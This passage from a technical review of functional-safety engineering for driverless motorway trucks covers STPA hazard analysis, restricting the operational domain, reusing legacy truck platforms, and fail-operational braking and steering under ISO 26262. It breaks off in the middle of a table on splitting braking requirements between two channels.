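Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a loss of control that can happen without anything breaking. *RL-STPA* (2026) lists five steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back.
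3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out why that could happen.
5. Write requirements that prevent it.

The control structure can include people and organisations. Kölln's (2023) dissertation on Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles, *Eignung und Anwendung der Gefahrenanalyse STPA zur Erarbeitung eines umfassenden Sicherheitsnachweises* (roughly, "suitability and use of STPA for a comprehensive safety case"), analyses control loops that link the legislature, the manufacturer and the authorities.

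An STPA of the aFAS truck would treat the crew of the work vehicle as a controller. The HARA found that a wrong mode display could lead the crew to drive on too early. An STPA would also cover reasons they might drive on too early when the display is right, such as sunlight making it unreadable or a colleague telling them the truck is ready. Comparing the two methods on this truck could show such differences, but it would show little about motorway braking, because a truck that stops from 12 km/h in 1.4 metres is unlikely to lose control of its trailer.

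STPA does not save work. Hawkins, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, cites the NHTSA study of a lane-centring system, which used both HAZOP and STPA. In the HAZOP, applying seven guide words to 24 functions produced 113 malfunctions, while STPA produced more than 1,000 causal factors. These counts can't be compared as numbers of dangers, since one malfunction can have many causes, and the whole study ended with five vehicle-level hazards. Hawkins considers the search for causes the hardest part of STPA. It has no systematic procedure and relies heavily on the engineers' knowledge and experience, so experts can overlook causes in STPA much as they can overlook scenes in a HARA.

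Engineers can use STPA and still follow ISO 26262. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) applied it to support the HARA in a fully automated vehicle project at the supplier Continental, and judged it effective and efficient. ISO 21448 suggests STPA for finding functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* extends the method for that purpose.

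### The command to brake

STPA distinguishes four ways in which a command can be unsafe, which *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out. For a tractor with a semi-trailer, an analysis of "brake" could begin like this:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The ADS does not brake for a stationary queue | The truck hits the last vehicle |
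| Given in the wrong context | The ADS slows the drive wheels on snow with an empty trailer | The truck jackknifes |
| Given too early or too late | The ADS starts braking only once it is in a tight exit bend | A trailer with a high load tips over |
| Lasts too long or not long enough | The ADS keeps the wheel brakes on down a long hill | The brakes overheat and are too weak at the bottom |

A truck jackknifes when the rear of the tractor slides sideways and the trailer pushes it round, so that the two fold together. Retarders, which slow a truck without wearing out the wheel brakes, can cause this because many of them act only on the tractor's drive wheels.

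Suppose the retarder applies a force of 20 kilonewtons. With a full trailer, the drive axle carries 11.5 tonnes, and the force equals about 18% of that weight. With an empty trailer, the axle carries 5 tonnes, and the force equals 41% of the weight. If packed snow can transmit a force of about 25% of the weight on a wheel, the drive wheels grip with the full trailer but slide with the empty one, so the same command is dangerous only when the trailer is empty.

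The analysts then have to ask why the ADS might give that command. One possible reason is a broken load sensor, which an ordinary HARA would probably identify. But the trailer may have no load sensor, and the software may be set to treat it as full because most trailers on the route are. Or the ADS may have the correct load but an estimate of the road surface based on an hour-old weather report. Another system may also be meant to switch off the retarder when the wheels slip, and it may react too slowly for an empty trailer. Each reason leads to a different requirement, such as weighing the truck before it leaves the depot or using the brakes on all wheels when the load is unknown.

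At least one developer of driverless trucks, PlusAI, combines STPA with ISO 21448, as *PlusAI Safety Analysis Framework (SAF)* (Lathi and Dingli, 2026) describes. In the paper's example, the automated driving system brakes hard for an empty plastic bag on a motorway. The analysis records the flaw (the software cannot tell whether light debris is dangerous), the trigger (the bag) and the situation (motorway speed with a car close behind). The vague instruction to prevent unintended braking then becomes a testable requirement to distinguish light, harmless debris from real obstacles.

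The example also shows how easily a situation can be defined too narrowly. With an empty trailer on a slippery road, braking for the bag could endanger people in the next lane as well as the car behind. PlusAI's account is an illustration without hazard counts. No developer appears to have published a comparison of these methods on a Level 4 motorway truck.

### Restricting where and how the truck drives

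Supporters of narrowing the driving task have an obvious answer to the problem of endless situations. If the ODD is small enough, they can say, the list becomes finite. Trucks are a demanding test of this, because their behaviour varies more than that of cars. Even a coarse list might need these values:

| Variable | Values | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Empty, half full, full | An empty trailer reduces grip on the drive axle |
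| Trailer | Box, flatbed, tanker, container | Liquid in a half-full tanker moves in bends |
| Gradient | Level, uphill, downhill | A 6% descent lengthens the stopping distance |
| Brake temperature | Normal, hot | Hot brakes lose force |
| Work zone | None, narrowed lanes, lanes moved to the other carriageway | Old markings may contradict new ones |

These make 216 combinations. Multiplying them by the six deviations and the 144 scenes that the aFAS totals imply would give about 187,000 cases. If automatic filtering removed the same share as in aFAS, about 12,800 would remain, and judging them at five minutes each would take about 1,070 hours. A small team could do that in a few months. But if each of the five variables had twice as many values, the work would take about 34,000 hours.

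Some dangers come only from combinations of variables, so treating the variables one at a time would be quicker but would miss them. A 40-tonne truck descending a 6% gradient at 80 km/h has to get rid of roughly 430 kilowatts to hold its speed. Suppose the wheel brakes do this alone for 5 kilometres, and the heat reduces the deceleration they could achieve on a level road from 5 to 3 metres per second squared. The braking distance on the slope then grows from 56 to 102 metres. If a work zone at the bottom has caused a queue, the truck may be unable to stop in time, although it could have handled either the slope or the queue alone.

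Restricting the ODD shortens the list. If the truck pulls only box trailers and never drives through work zones, the 216 combinations fall to 18. The operator can enforce some restrictions before departure by checking the trailer, weighing the load and measuring the brake temperature.

Some design limits cannot be enforced. A road crew may close a lane an hour after the truck has left, so the analysis must include a truck that meets a work zone it was supposed to avoid. Bagschik and colleagues included conditions outside the design limits for the same reason. The engineers need not analyse every layout of cones and temporary markings, but they must show that the truck recognises a work zone early enough and can stop safely before it.

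Restricting the ODD also does little to limit what other road users do. Graubohm and colleagues cite research on German motorways that found too many scenarios to analyse by hand, even with the ODD limited to one type of road. They recommend starting with a few important scenarios and analysing an exhaustive set later in development.

A list of dangerous situations is finite once engineers have chosen the variables and their values, but they cannot prove that they chose the right ones. A smaller operational design domain (ODD) gives them fewer chances to be wrong but does not remove the problem. Warg and colleagues argue that engineers can avoid this problem in the safety goals by writing them as limits on accident frequency. Engineers still face it when they gather evidence that the truck meets those limits.

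### Counting the hazards that still turn up

Experience on the road could show how much the lists miss. Lathi and Dingli describe a truck that slows more than necessary because dust from a construction site hides the lane. The engineers add the dust cloud to their analysis as a new trigger, simulate it and improve the software. To judge how much the list still misses, outsiders need to know how often engineers make such additions, and PlusAI gives no rate.

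Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a simple way to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new type, which is to divide the number of types that have occurred exactly once by the total number of events. If a fleet has recorded 2,000 unexpected manoeuvres and 60 types have occurred only once, that chance is about 3%. If the total later reaches 20,000 and only 40 types have occurred once, the chance has fallen to 0.2% and the list is becoming more complete. If instead 600 types have occurred once, the chance is still 3%, and critics who doubt that the list can be completed have a strong case.

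Even a year without a new type of hazard would leave considerable doubt about unknown hazards. A hundred trucks that each drive 3,000 hours a year accumulate 300,000 hours. If no new type of hazard appears in that time, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that new types appear less than once in 100,000 hours. If one in a hundred encounters with them killed someone, they could still cause up to one death in ten million hours, which would equal the EU's entire indicative limit.

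The estimate also depends on what counts as a new type. A company that files plastic bags, cardboard and dust under "harmless object" will report fewer discoveries than one that lists them separately. The company should therefore fix the categories in advance. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2024) describes a formal way to do this, which uses trees to sort recorded test drives into scenarios and measure how much of the intended domain they cover. The count would have to start again for a new region, a first winter or a different kind of trailer, because past driving under other conditions is weak evidence of what the truck will meet there.

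Operating records could also show which method of listing hazards works best. Before a motorway truck enters service, separate teams could analyse it with HAZOP, trees and STPA, each using one method, and an independent assessor could keep their lists unchanged. Whenever the fleet met a new hazard, the assessor would check which lists already included it. If one list repeatedly included hazards that were missing from the others, that would be much better evidence for its method than the length of the list.

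## Whether an existing truck design can be reused for driverless operation

Some hazards of a driverless truck come from the original truck design. Most developers add an ADS to a legacy platform, which is the existing set of electronic units, networks, sensors and actuators in a truck designed for a human driver. Truck makers have good commercial reasons to change that platform as little as possible. Engineers who favour a redesign argue that the platform relies on the driver in ways that are difficult to identify and even more difficult to remove.

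### The commercial case for reuse

*Challenges in architecting fully automated driving* (Mohan, Törngren and colleagues, 2016) presents arguments for and against reusing an existing truck design for driverless operation. Five of its eight authors worked at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and three at Scania.

Reusing a platform that took years to develop saves a truck maker from paying for the same functions twice. It is also the quickest way to get a driverless truck on the market. A truck keeps more of its resale value because later owners can rebuild it for other work, so the manufacturer can charge more for it when new. If driverless and conventional trucks share a platform, the manufacturer can keep this advantage and run a single product line.

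Reuse could also open the market to outside suppliers. If truck makers agreed on a standard interface, specialist companies could sell an ADS that fits several makes of truck. Truck makers could then offer automation while their own engineers were still learning the technology.

A truck with nobody aboard doesn't need a cab, and leaving it out would make every driverless truck much cheaper to build. But the control units inside the cab would have to move to places with more heat, water and vibration, and the wiring and power supply would have to change too. If driverless and conventional trucks shared a platform, buyers of conventional trucks would help pay for those changes. Separate product lines would avoid that, but the manufacturer would have to maintain both, and owners could no longer convert one kind of truck into the other.

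### Three layers of control and five ways to connect

The safety argument for redesign starts with the complexity of the existing platform. Mohan reproduces a map of the software in one 2013 Scania truck that shows about 1,400 functional elements and 15,000 communication links. Each link connects two elements, so the average element has about 21 links. Many of these dependencies build up as engineers add one function after another. Mohan and colleagues call the result *accidental complexity*, because a better design could remove it, unlike the complexity of driving itself.

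They simplify the platform to three layers:

- The bottom layer controls single actuators, such as the brakes or the engine.
- The middle layer controls the motion of the truck, using sensors that measure the truck itself, such as its speed.
- The top layer coordinates the others, using cameras, radar and satellite positioning to observe the surroundings.

Adaptive cruise control belongs to the top layer. It uses radar to choose a speed and passes that speed to the ordinary cruise control in the middle layer, which commands the engine and brakes.

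The researchers compare five ways to connect an ADS to these layers:

1. A robot sits in the driver's seat, turns the wheel and presses the pedals. It has no electrical connection to the truck.
2. The ADS connects electrically at the driver's level. It uses the functions a driver could use and reaches the lower layers only where a driver already could.
3. The ADS bypasses the top layer and commands the middle one. It can switch off driver-assistance functions that get in its way, but it cannot command single actuators.
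4. Engineers modify the platform and distribute parts of the ADS across it. Each unit works out the details of the commands it receives and reports only what the level above needs.
5. Engineers design the whole vehicle from a clean slate.

In cases 1 to 3, the platform stays unchanged. The ADS may use an existing component only through its existing interface and for its original purpose, so that the truck maker does not have to repeat the component's safety work.

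### A burst tyre

If a front tyre bursts at 80 km/h, a human driver hears the bang, feels the truck pull to one side and steers against it.

The robot in case 1 gets no data from the truck. Its developers have to give it microphones and vibration sensors and make sure it can tell a burst tyre from a pothole. Even then it can only steer and brake through the driver's controls.

In case 2 the ADS might receive an electronic tyre-pressure warning, but the detailed wheel data would probably stay on a local network that the ADS cannot read. To tell whether the warning means a burst front tyre or a slow leak in a rear one, the ADS needs a stored model of how the truck can fail and what each failure looks like from outside.

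In case 4 the engineers can change the brake controller itself. It could detect the burst from the wheel speeds, counter the pull by braking a wheel on the other side, and report to the ADS how much braking force is left. The ADS would then only have to choose where to stop.

### A cruise control that switches itself off

Adaptive cruise control is *fail-silent*, meaning it switches off when it detects a fault. If this happens while the ADS in case 2 is using it to hold a loaded truck at 80 km/h on a 5% descent, the truck gains about 14 km/h in ten seconds unless something else slows it. The ADS therefore has to detect that it has switched off and control the brakes directly. Mohan and colleagues doubt that the driver-level interface allows this, and think this problem may rule out case 2.

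In case 3 the ADS can avoid the problem by bypassing adaptive cruise control, but the lower-level functions may also shut down after a fault. Case 4 is the only one in which engineers can redesign those functions to keep working.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Safety | Availability after a fault | Verification | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot | Needs its own sensors for noise, vibration and smoke | Platform functions shut down; the robot's moving parts can fail too | Must show that the robot matches an expert driver | Platform unchanged, but more sensors |
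| 2. Driver-level interface | Hidden interactions with existing functions are hardest to control | Platform functions shut down | Commands are easier to test than a robot, interactions are not | Low at first |
| 3. Deeper integration | Finer control, but the same hidden dependencies | Platform functions shut down | Much as in case 2 | Low at first |
| 4. Modified platform | Engineers can separate critical functions from the rest | Functions can keep working | Every new backup mode needs tests | Higher at first, but spread over years |
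| 5. Clean slate | Allows the cleanest separation | Functions can keep working | Easiest if the design is modular | Highest, with two platforms to maintain |

The robot has some security advantage because it has no electrical connection to the truck, so it is the least exposed to weaknesses in the truck's networks. This exposure grows from case 2 to case 4.

Mohan and colleagues conclude that case 4 or 5 will be unavoidable in the long run. To keep driving after a fault, an ADS needs information about what failed and what still works, and the existing platform keeps much of that information on local networks. Running extra cables to every sensor and network needed would soon become impractical. It is easier to process the information where it arises and pass on a summary, which requires changing the platform. The researchers consider case 3 the best short-term choice and case 4 the most promising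 for a company that cannot afford to start again.

The study compares the five designs through reasoned analysis, without building any of them or measuring how often one would fail. According to Mohan, a workshop of eleven people chose the points of comparison, and participants in a second workshop scored the cases from 1 to 5 on eleven factors, such as upfront cost and ease of verification. The study considers only Level 5 automation. A Level 4 truck that can safely stop anywhere in a small operational design domain could tolerate functions that switch themselves off.

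The definitions also make the prediction easier to fulfil. Cases 1 to 3 allow no changes to the platform, so modifying one brake controller is enough to put a truck in case 4. The stronger claim is that the truck will need changes so that it can keep working after a fault.

### Finding where the brakes rely on a driver

A company that reuses its brake system has to find out what the system relies on the driver to do. Mohan, Törngren and Behere (2017), in *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving*, propose starting from the diagnostic specification, which most truck makers already have. For each *monitor*, a software check for faults, it lists the trigger, the system's reaction and the warning lamp that comes on. Mechanics use the trouble codes from these monitors to find the part that needs replacing.

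An expert on the subsystem answers ten groups of questions about the monitors. These include whether a monitor checks a part that only a driver uses, such as the pedal, and whether a driver would notice the fault from a noise or a jerk and the designers treated it as less serious for that reason. They also include which checks a driver makes before setting off, and what happens elsewhere in the truck if the monitor misses the fault. The expert can answer without knowing how the ADS will work. The architects responsible for the design of the whole vehicle use the answers to write requirements for the functional safety concept.

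The researchers tried the method on Scania's electronic braking system, which the company buys complete from a supplier. It could already accept braking requests electronically, so the ADS needed no new interface for that. But the specification listed more than 700 monitors, which the researchers reduced in stages:

| Monitors remaining after each stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Full specification | Over 700 |
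| Without faults in other parts of the truck, such as missing network messages | About 500 |
| Without monitors that light only a yellow lamp | About 330 |
| Without most trailer monitors, the brake pedal and repeats for each wheel | 60 |
| Without faults that existing start-up checks can find | About 40 |

Each of the last 40 concerned a failure that the brake system could not handle alone, and each led to requirements for the ADS.

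One of the monitors relied on the driver's reaction to detect a brake failure. If the truck does not slow as expected, the driver presses the pedal harder, and the software treats the steadily rising demand as a sign that the brakes are not working properly. An ADS could detect the failure by measuring the truck's speed relative to its surroundings. If it requests a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the truck should slow by about 11 km/h every second once the brakes have built up pressure. If the truck slows by only 5 km/h every second, the ADS should request more braking and treat the shortfall as a fault.

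The figure of 40 is probably too low. The researchers removed about 170 monitors because these lit only a yellow lamp, which usually meant that a failure might happen later. They assumed that the truck could check for these problems before it set off, but a yellow-lamp fault can also appear during a long trip. The lamp colours were also chosen for trucks with drivers, so they may reflect the reliance on a driver that the researchers were trying to find. The researchers used the colours where they lacked detailed knowledge, partly because the brake expert was unavailable and architects responsible for the brakes took part instead.

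The method also depends on how carefully the original engineers wrote the specification. Brakes have always been critical to safety, but headlights may have received less attention because a driver sees at once when they go out. If a driverless truck's cameras need the headlights at night, the failure of a poorly monitored lamp could leave the ADS without usable camera images.

### Recording what the architects do not know

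Scania's architects also needed a way to make decisions before they had all the facts. The functional safety concept depends on a preliminary architecture, but ISO 26262 does not specify what that architecture should contain or how to design it. *ATRIUM* (Mohan, Roos and colleagues, 2017) found that companies usually settle the architecture by agreement among experts, who rarely write down their reasons.

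The paper gives the example of a Level 3 truck designed to give its user ten seconds to take over. A fuse blows, and the forward camera that finds the lane markings stops working. The architects could add a high-accuracy satellite receiver, use the side radars to follow roadside noise barriers, require the truck always to follow another vehicle, or add detailed maps and a lidar. Each option depends on something they do not yet know. For instance, the radar option works only where there are barriers, and nobody has measured how precisely the radars can locate them.

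ATRIUM, short for "architectural refinement using uncertainty management", is a process for such decisions:

1. The architects list the parts of the truck, the ways each can fail and what the truck should do after a failure.
2. They take each combination of part and failure and check whether the existing design still does what it should. If not, they propose one or more changes.
3. When a fact is missing, they write down an assumption, continue working and send a question to an expert. If the expert cannot answer immediately, the question becomes a task with a named person and a deadline.
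4. If an answer contradicts an assumption, they repeat the analysis for every combination that depended on it.
5. Once they have analysed every combination, they choose a set of changes and record why they rejected the others. Unfinished tasks go on a list of project risks.

They make the choice last because one change may solve several problems.

The records are useful when a test result invalidates an earlier decision. In one of Mohan's examples, a safety argument depends on a side camera and a radar covering the same area, but road spray turns out to blind the camera 40% of the time. Engineers can follow the links to find every decision that relied on the camera.

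### ATRIUM at Scania

The researchers applied ATRIUM to a Level 3 motorway function early in development. After a fault, the truck had to slow gradually and leave more space around it while waiting for the user to take over. If the user did not, it had to stop in its lane. The truck therefore had to retain some vision, steering and braking after any single failure.

The team narrowed the platform to about 25 parts and considered three types of failure: complete loss of a function, loss of power and loss of communication. This gave about 80 combinations. The existing design, including changes that Scania had already planned, could cope with all but nine.

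One problem was a gateway that connected two sections of the truck's network. If it failed, the sections could no longer exchange messages, and the truck might be unable to make a safe stop. The architects could add a second connection or give each section a basic stopping function. They could also move some units to another section, but a network expert first had to test whether that section had enough capacity. The architects worked from an assumption about the capacity until the results arrived.

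The first round produced about 40 questions. Experts resolved 25, and about ten became tasks. Around 30% of the questions and tasks, roughly a dozen, revealed wrong assumptions and led to rework, even though Scania's own engineers had developed the platform. A newcomer to the architecture group helped uncover unstated assumptions, and the researchers recommend mixing experienced and newer staff.

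Scania adopted ATRIUM as a standard way of working on highly automated functions, but there is less evidence that it leads to better designs. A control group of architects analysed the same function using the usual methods. Mohan and colleagues reported that the two sets of results were comparable except in documentation and traceability, but Mohan later described ATRIUM's results as better. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence that ATRIUM improves documentation and traceability.

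The study covered one function, and the people who developed the process also ran the trial. They considered only single failures; testing every pair of the 80 combinations would have added more than 3,000 cases. Even so, the nine problems found in this truck, which still had someone in the cab, are the most concrete evidence from this research that a truck designed for a driver needs changes.

### What truck makers have built since

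Manufacturers' descriptions offer a rough test of the 2016 prediction. In Heavy Duty Trucking's *Daimler's Redundant Chassis for Autonomous-Truck Operation* (2021), Daimler Truck described a Freightliner chassis for Level 4 with backups for the brakes, steering, low-voltage power and network. The company planned to combine it with driving software from either Torc or Waymo. Torc describes the resulting truck as an "autonomous-ready" version of the Freightliner Cascadia. That is close to case 4, because the manufacturer has modified an established truck for automation.

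Volvo did something similar with the VNL Autonomous, which uses an ADS from the American developer Aurora. Heavy Duty Trucking quotes a statement describing the truck as "purpose-built for autonomy", but it is a version of Volvo's VNL tractor, so case 4 fits better than case 5. Volvo installs Aurora's equipment at its own factory in Virginia. According to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Volvo still had to validate the vehicle-level firmware before the trucks could drive without a person. Volvo plans to start in the first quarter of 2027, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

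PACCAR, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, is also developing a platform for Aurora's system. Aurora plans to combine the platform with its third-generation hardware, which should enter production in the second half of 2027. In July 2026, PACCAR's chief executive said the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its trucks.

Aurora has bought International LT tractors and hired the engineering company Roush to convert them. Roush installs redundant systems as well as the driving hardware, according to IMPO's *Roush to Manufacture 1,000 Aurora Driverless Trucks a Year*. The trucks launched in July 2026, according to Lockridge (2026), *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. Roush also converts trucks for another American developer, Kodiak, adding a safety computer and redundant actuators, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.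 Both conversions change the platform, so they are closest to case 4, although someone other than the truck maker does the work. Kodiak began driverless operations for one customer in December 2024, but Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that trucks on the Dallas–Houston motorway route still carried an observer in September 2026.

The Swedish company Einride comes closest to designing a driverless truck from scratch. Two of its cabless electric trucks haul freight every day between a logistics company's sites in Marysville, Ohio, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio* (2026). But Einride is also moving towards reuse, with a plan to put its ADS into an electric truck from DAF, PACCAR's European brand, according to Salisbury's *Einride and DAF target Level 4 autonomous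 electric trucks* (2026). This will be case 4 if DAF modifies its electronics for the purpose, or case 2 or 3 if Einride uses the existing interfaces.

| Truck | Who adapts or designs the truck | Who supplies the ADS | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freightliner Cascadia | Daimler Truck | Torc, its subsidiary | 4 |
| Volvo VNL Autonomous | Volvo | Aurora | 4 |
| PACCAR's planned platform | PACCAR | Aurora | 4 |
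| International LT | Roush, for Aurora | Aurora | 4, as a conversion |
| Kodiak's converted trucks | Roush, for Kodiak | Kodiak | 4, as a conversion |
| DAF electric truck | DAF and Einride | Einride | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Einride truck without a cab | Einride | Einride | 5 |

The matches are approximate because companies usually name the backup systems in their announcements but seldom the layer at which the ADS gives its commands. Still, the five trucks listed under case 4 all involve changes to a conventional platform, as Mohan and colleagues expected. They were less accurate about who would supply the ADS. They associated outside suppliers mainly with cases 1 and 2, where the ADS stays separate from the platform, but outside suppliers have continued to provide the ADS even as the platforms have changed. The conversions also show that a developer can modify a truck without waiting for its manufacturer.

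### Who is responsible when the truck itself fails

A disagreement between PACCAR and Aurora shows that responsibility can be difficult to divide. In May 2025, shortly after Aurora began driverless deliveries, PACCAR asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat because the base vehicle contained prototype parts. In a statement published by Heavy Duty Trucking, Aurora agreed but said the person was unnecessary, citing its safety case of nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. The person would only observe, not operate the truck.

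Road experience could not settle the question. By January 2026, Aurora reported more than 250,000 driverless miles, or about 5,000 hours at 50 mph. Even if PACCAR trucks drove all those miles and no prototype part failed, this would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than once per roughly 1,700 hours.

With a factory-built truck, the manufacturer can be responsible for the platform and its backup systems and the ADS developer for the driving, but they still need to agree on what each will provide to the other. Suppose the manufacturer specifies that the backup brakes start working within half a second and slow a loaded truck by 3 metres per second squared. The ADS developer calculates a stopping distance of 93 metres from 80 km/h and sets the truck's speed and following distance accordingly. If a later change to the brakes reduces the deceleration to 2.5 metres per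 second squared, the truck needs 110 metres to stop, 17 more than the ADS developer planned for, even though each company's software could still pass its own tests.

Converting an existing truck gives the ADS developer more control, but the developer also has to prove more about the truck's safety. Aurora completed a safety case for the converted International trucks before launching them. To reassess the parts it keeps, the developer needs detailed information about the brakes and electronics, such as the diagnostic specifications that Scania's architects could consult in-house.

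More companies may still become involved. For its third generation of hardware, Aurora is working with AUMOVIO, formerly part of the supplier Continental, on a fallback system that can be mass-produced. If a PACCAR truck with this equipment loses its main driving computer, a safe stop will depend on Aurora's software detecting the failure, AUMOVIO's system taking over, and PACCAR's brakes and steering responding to its commands. Testing each company's part separately cannot show that this sequence works, so someone has to test all of it on the finished truck.

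## Which functions must keep working after a fault

A driverless truck needs its brakes and steering to stop safely, so it cannot switch them off when they develop a fault. Engineers disagree about whether ISO 26262 already covers functions that must keep working after a fault. Schildbach thinks the standard tacitly assumes that a faulty system can shut down. Defenders of the standard can point to the 2018 edition, which defines a mode for the time between a fault and a safe stop and includes guidance on functions that must stay available.

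A HARA can produce a requirement that a function keep working after a fault. Becker and colleagues rated unexpected loss of lane centring ASIL D at automation Level 3 and above, and the corresponding safety goal is to keep the vehicle steering. The rating does not specify how well the function must work after the fault, for how long, or where the truck may stop.

### Emergency operation and its time limits

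ISO 26262 calls the mode between the reaction to a fault and the safe state *emergency operation*. An item needs this mode when it cannot reach a safe state directly or in time, or cannot stay in one. Performance may be lower during emergency operation.

Suppose the steering motor loses power while a truck is travelling at 80 km/h round a motorway bend with a radius of 500 metres. In the worst case, the front wheels straighten at once and the truck goes straight. If its side was 60 centimetres from the lane marking, it reaches the marking after about 25 metres, or 1.1 seconds. A second steering motor has to take over before then and keep working until the truck has stopped.

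| Time limit | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detection time interval | From the fault to its detection | 0.1 s |
| Fault-tolerant time interval | From the fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts | 1.1 s |
| Emergency operation time interval | How long emergency operation lasts | 11 s, if the truck brakes at 2 m/s² |
| Emergency operation tolerance time interval | The longest it may last without unreasonable risk | The engineers' decision, perhaps 30 s |

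The first edition already included emergency operation but defined its length by how long the safety concept needed it. The 2018 edition defines the limit by risk, so engineers have to justify the 30 seconds.

The fault-tolerant time interval is partly subjective. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), engineers can record precisely when a fault occurs but use their judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. In the bend, one team might choose the moment the truck reaches the marking, while another might choose the moment it would touch a truck of the same width in the middle of the next lane, which comes after 1.6 seconds.

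Clause 12 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) covers availability in about twelve pages, including how to identify when a function must stay available, operation after the reaction to a fault, and ASIL decomposition of fault-tolerant items. But ISO describes Part 10 as informative only, so a company can comply with ISO 26262 without following it.

ISO 26262 also doesn't define "fail-operational", the word most engineers use for functions that must not switch off. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) cites 22 publications that use such terms without defining them. Some publications that do define "fail-operational" mean that a system keeps a core function until it reaches a safe state, while others mean that it keeps its full function and continues normal operation. A truck maker that orders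 fail-operational brakes could therefore get brakes that can make only one gentle stop after a fault, when it needed brakes that would work for the rest of the trip.

### A minimal risk manoeuvre, step by step

Suppose a loaded truck is travelling at 80 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway. A short circuit disables one of its two power supplies, which shuts down one of its two steering motors and one of its two brake controllers. The times below are illustrative.

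1. Within 0.1 seconds, the second brake controller detects that messages from the first have stopped.
2. The second steering motor and brake controller take over 0.3 seconds later. The truck has travelled 9 metres since the fault. In the 500-metre bend, it would be about 8 centimetres off course.
3. The ADS works out which functions remain and chooses a stopping place. If the sensors on the right-hand side have lost power, it cannot check the hard shoulder and has to stop in its lane.
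4. The truck switches on its hazard lights and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, while the second motor keeps it in the lane.
5. Once it has stopped, it applies the parking brake, which uses springs and therefore holds without air pressure or electricity.
6. The ADS reports its position to a control centre, which can ask the road authority to close the lane. Nobody is aboard to set out a warning triangle.

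At 80 km/h the truck moves at 22.2 metres per second. Braking to a stop at 2 metres per second squared takes 22.2 ÷ 2 = 11.1 seconds, and the truck covers 22.2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 123 metres.

Gentle braking protects the traffic behind. If the driver of the following vehicle reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by only 3.4 metres. But the truck takes longer to stop for anything in front of it. If a stationary queue is 100 metres ahead and the truck keeps braking at 2 metres per second squared, it hits the last vehicle at 35 km/h. The equipment that still works after the fault must therefore include a sensor that can detect the queue and a braking system that can brake harder in response.

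### In the lane, on the shoulder or at an exit

The choice of stopping place determines how much of the truck has to keep working.

| | In its lane | On the hard shoulder | At an exit 5 km ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 s | 21 s | About 5 min |
| Distance | 123 m | 345 m | 5 km |
| Steering | Hold the lane | Change lanes once | Follow the road and the exit bend |
| Sensors | Forward | Forward, right side and rear | Nearly all those used in normal driving |
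| Engine | Not needed | Rarely needed | Needed |
| Danger after stopping | Traffic approaches from behind at full speed | Traffic passes close by | Little |

The shoulder figures include ten seconds at 80 km/h to confirm that the shoulder is free before the truck brakes and moves over. The exit figures are based on the truck slowing to 60 km/h.

Stopping in the lane needs the least equipment but is the most dangerous option. If the lane carries 600 vehicles an hour and stays open for 20 minutes after the truck stops, 200 vehicles have to avoid the truck. If one driver in 10,000 fails to avoid it, the chance of a collision is about 2% per stop. Suppose one such collision in ten is fatal and each truck stops in its lane once in 10,000 hours. These stops alone would cause two deaths in ten million hours, twice the EU's indicative limit for all causes.

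Engineers have to decide whether a truck stopped in a motorway lane is in a safe state. If it is, the truck needs about eleven seconds of emergency operation, and the existing guidance looks adequate. If it isn't, critics are right that the truck must be designed to keep driving after a fault. An operator can avoid part of the problem by using only roads with a continuous hard shoulder.

At low speed, few functions must keep working after a fault. The depot vans that Pandey and colleagues analysed must be able to make an immediate full stop despite any single failure in the brakes, but no safety goal requires their steering to keep working.

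### Safety goals for steering and brakes

*Safety Goals and Functional Safety Requirements for Actuation Systems of Automated Vehicles* (2016), by Stolte, Bagschik and Maurer of the aFAS team, sets out what an automated vehicle requires of its steering, brakes and drive. They applied STPA to the commands that pass between the controllers and derived 20 safety goals in ten pairs. In each pair, one goal requires an action whenever safety depends on it, and the other forbids that action at any other time. For example, the brake controller must engage the brakes when, and only when, required.

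The protective truck in aFAS had safety goals to prevent both unwanted braking and loss of braking, but its only steering goal was to prevent unwanted steering. If its steering stopped responding, the truck could stop. The researchers say this solution does not suit vehicles with a wider range of functions and higher speeds.

For these vehicles, the researchers require every controller to be fail-operational and to have a continuous power supply. Each controller must also monitor the parts it controls and report any loss of performance to the level above. They would accept a fail-safe controller if other actuators could compensate for its failure in every case. They assigned no ASILs, because those depend on the vehicle's task, and they were unsure whether some of the measures were excessive. Requiring a fail-operational drive controller may well be excessive, since a truck that only has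 to stop does not need its engine.

### Splitting the braking requirement between two channels

Truck brakes use compressed air. In a truck with electronic braking, a controller opens valves that set the air pressure at the wheels. Separate air reservoirs for different axles protect against a leak in one circuit. If the air pressure falls too far, springs apply the parking brakes on some of the axles. This will stop the truck, but the ADS cannot control how hard the springs brake. A driverless truck therefore needs a second electronic channel to replace the driver's brake pedal.

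Two channels allow ASIL decomposition, but only for some of the requirements.

| Requirement | ASIL | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
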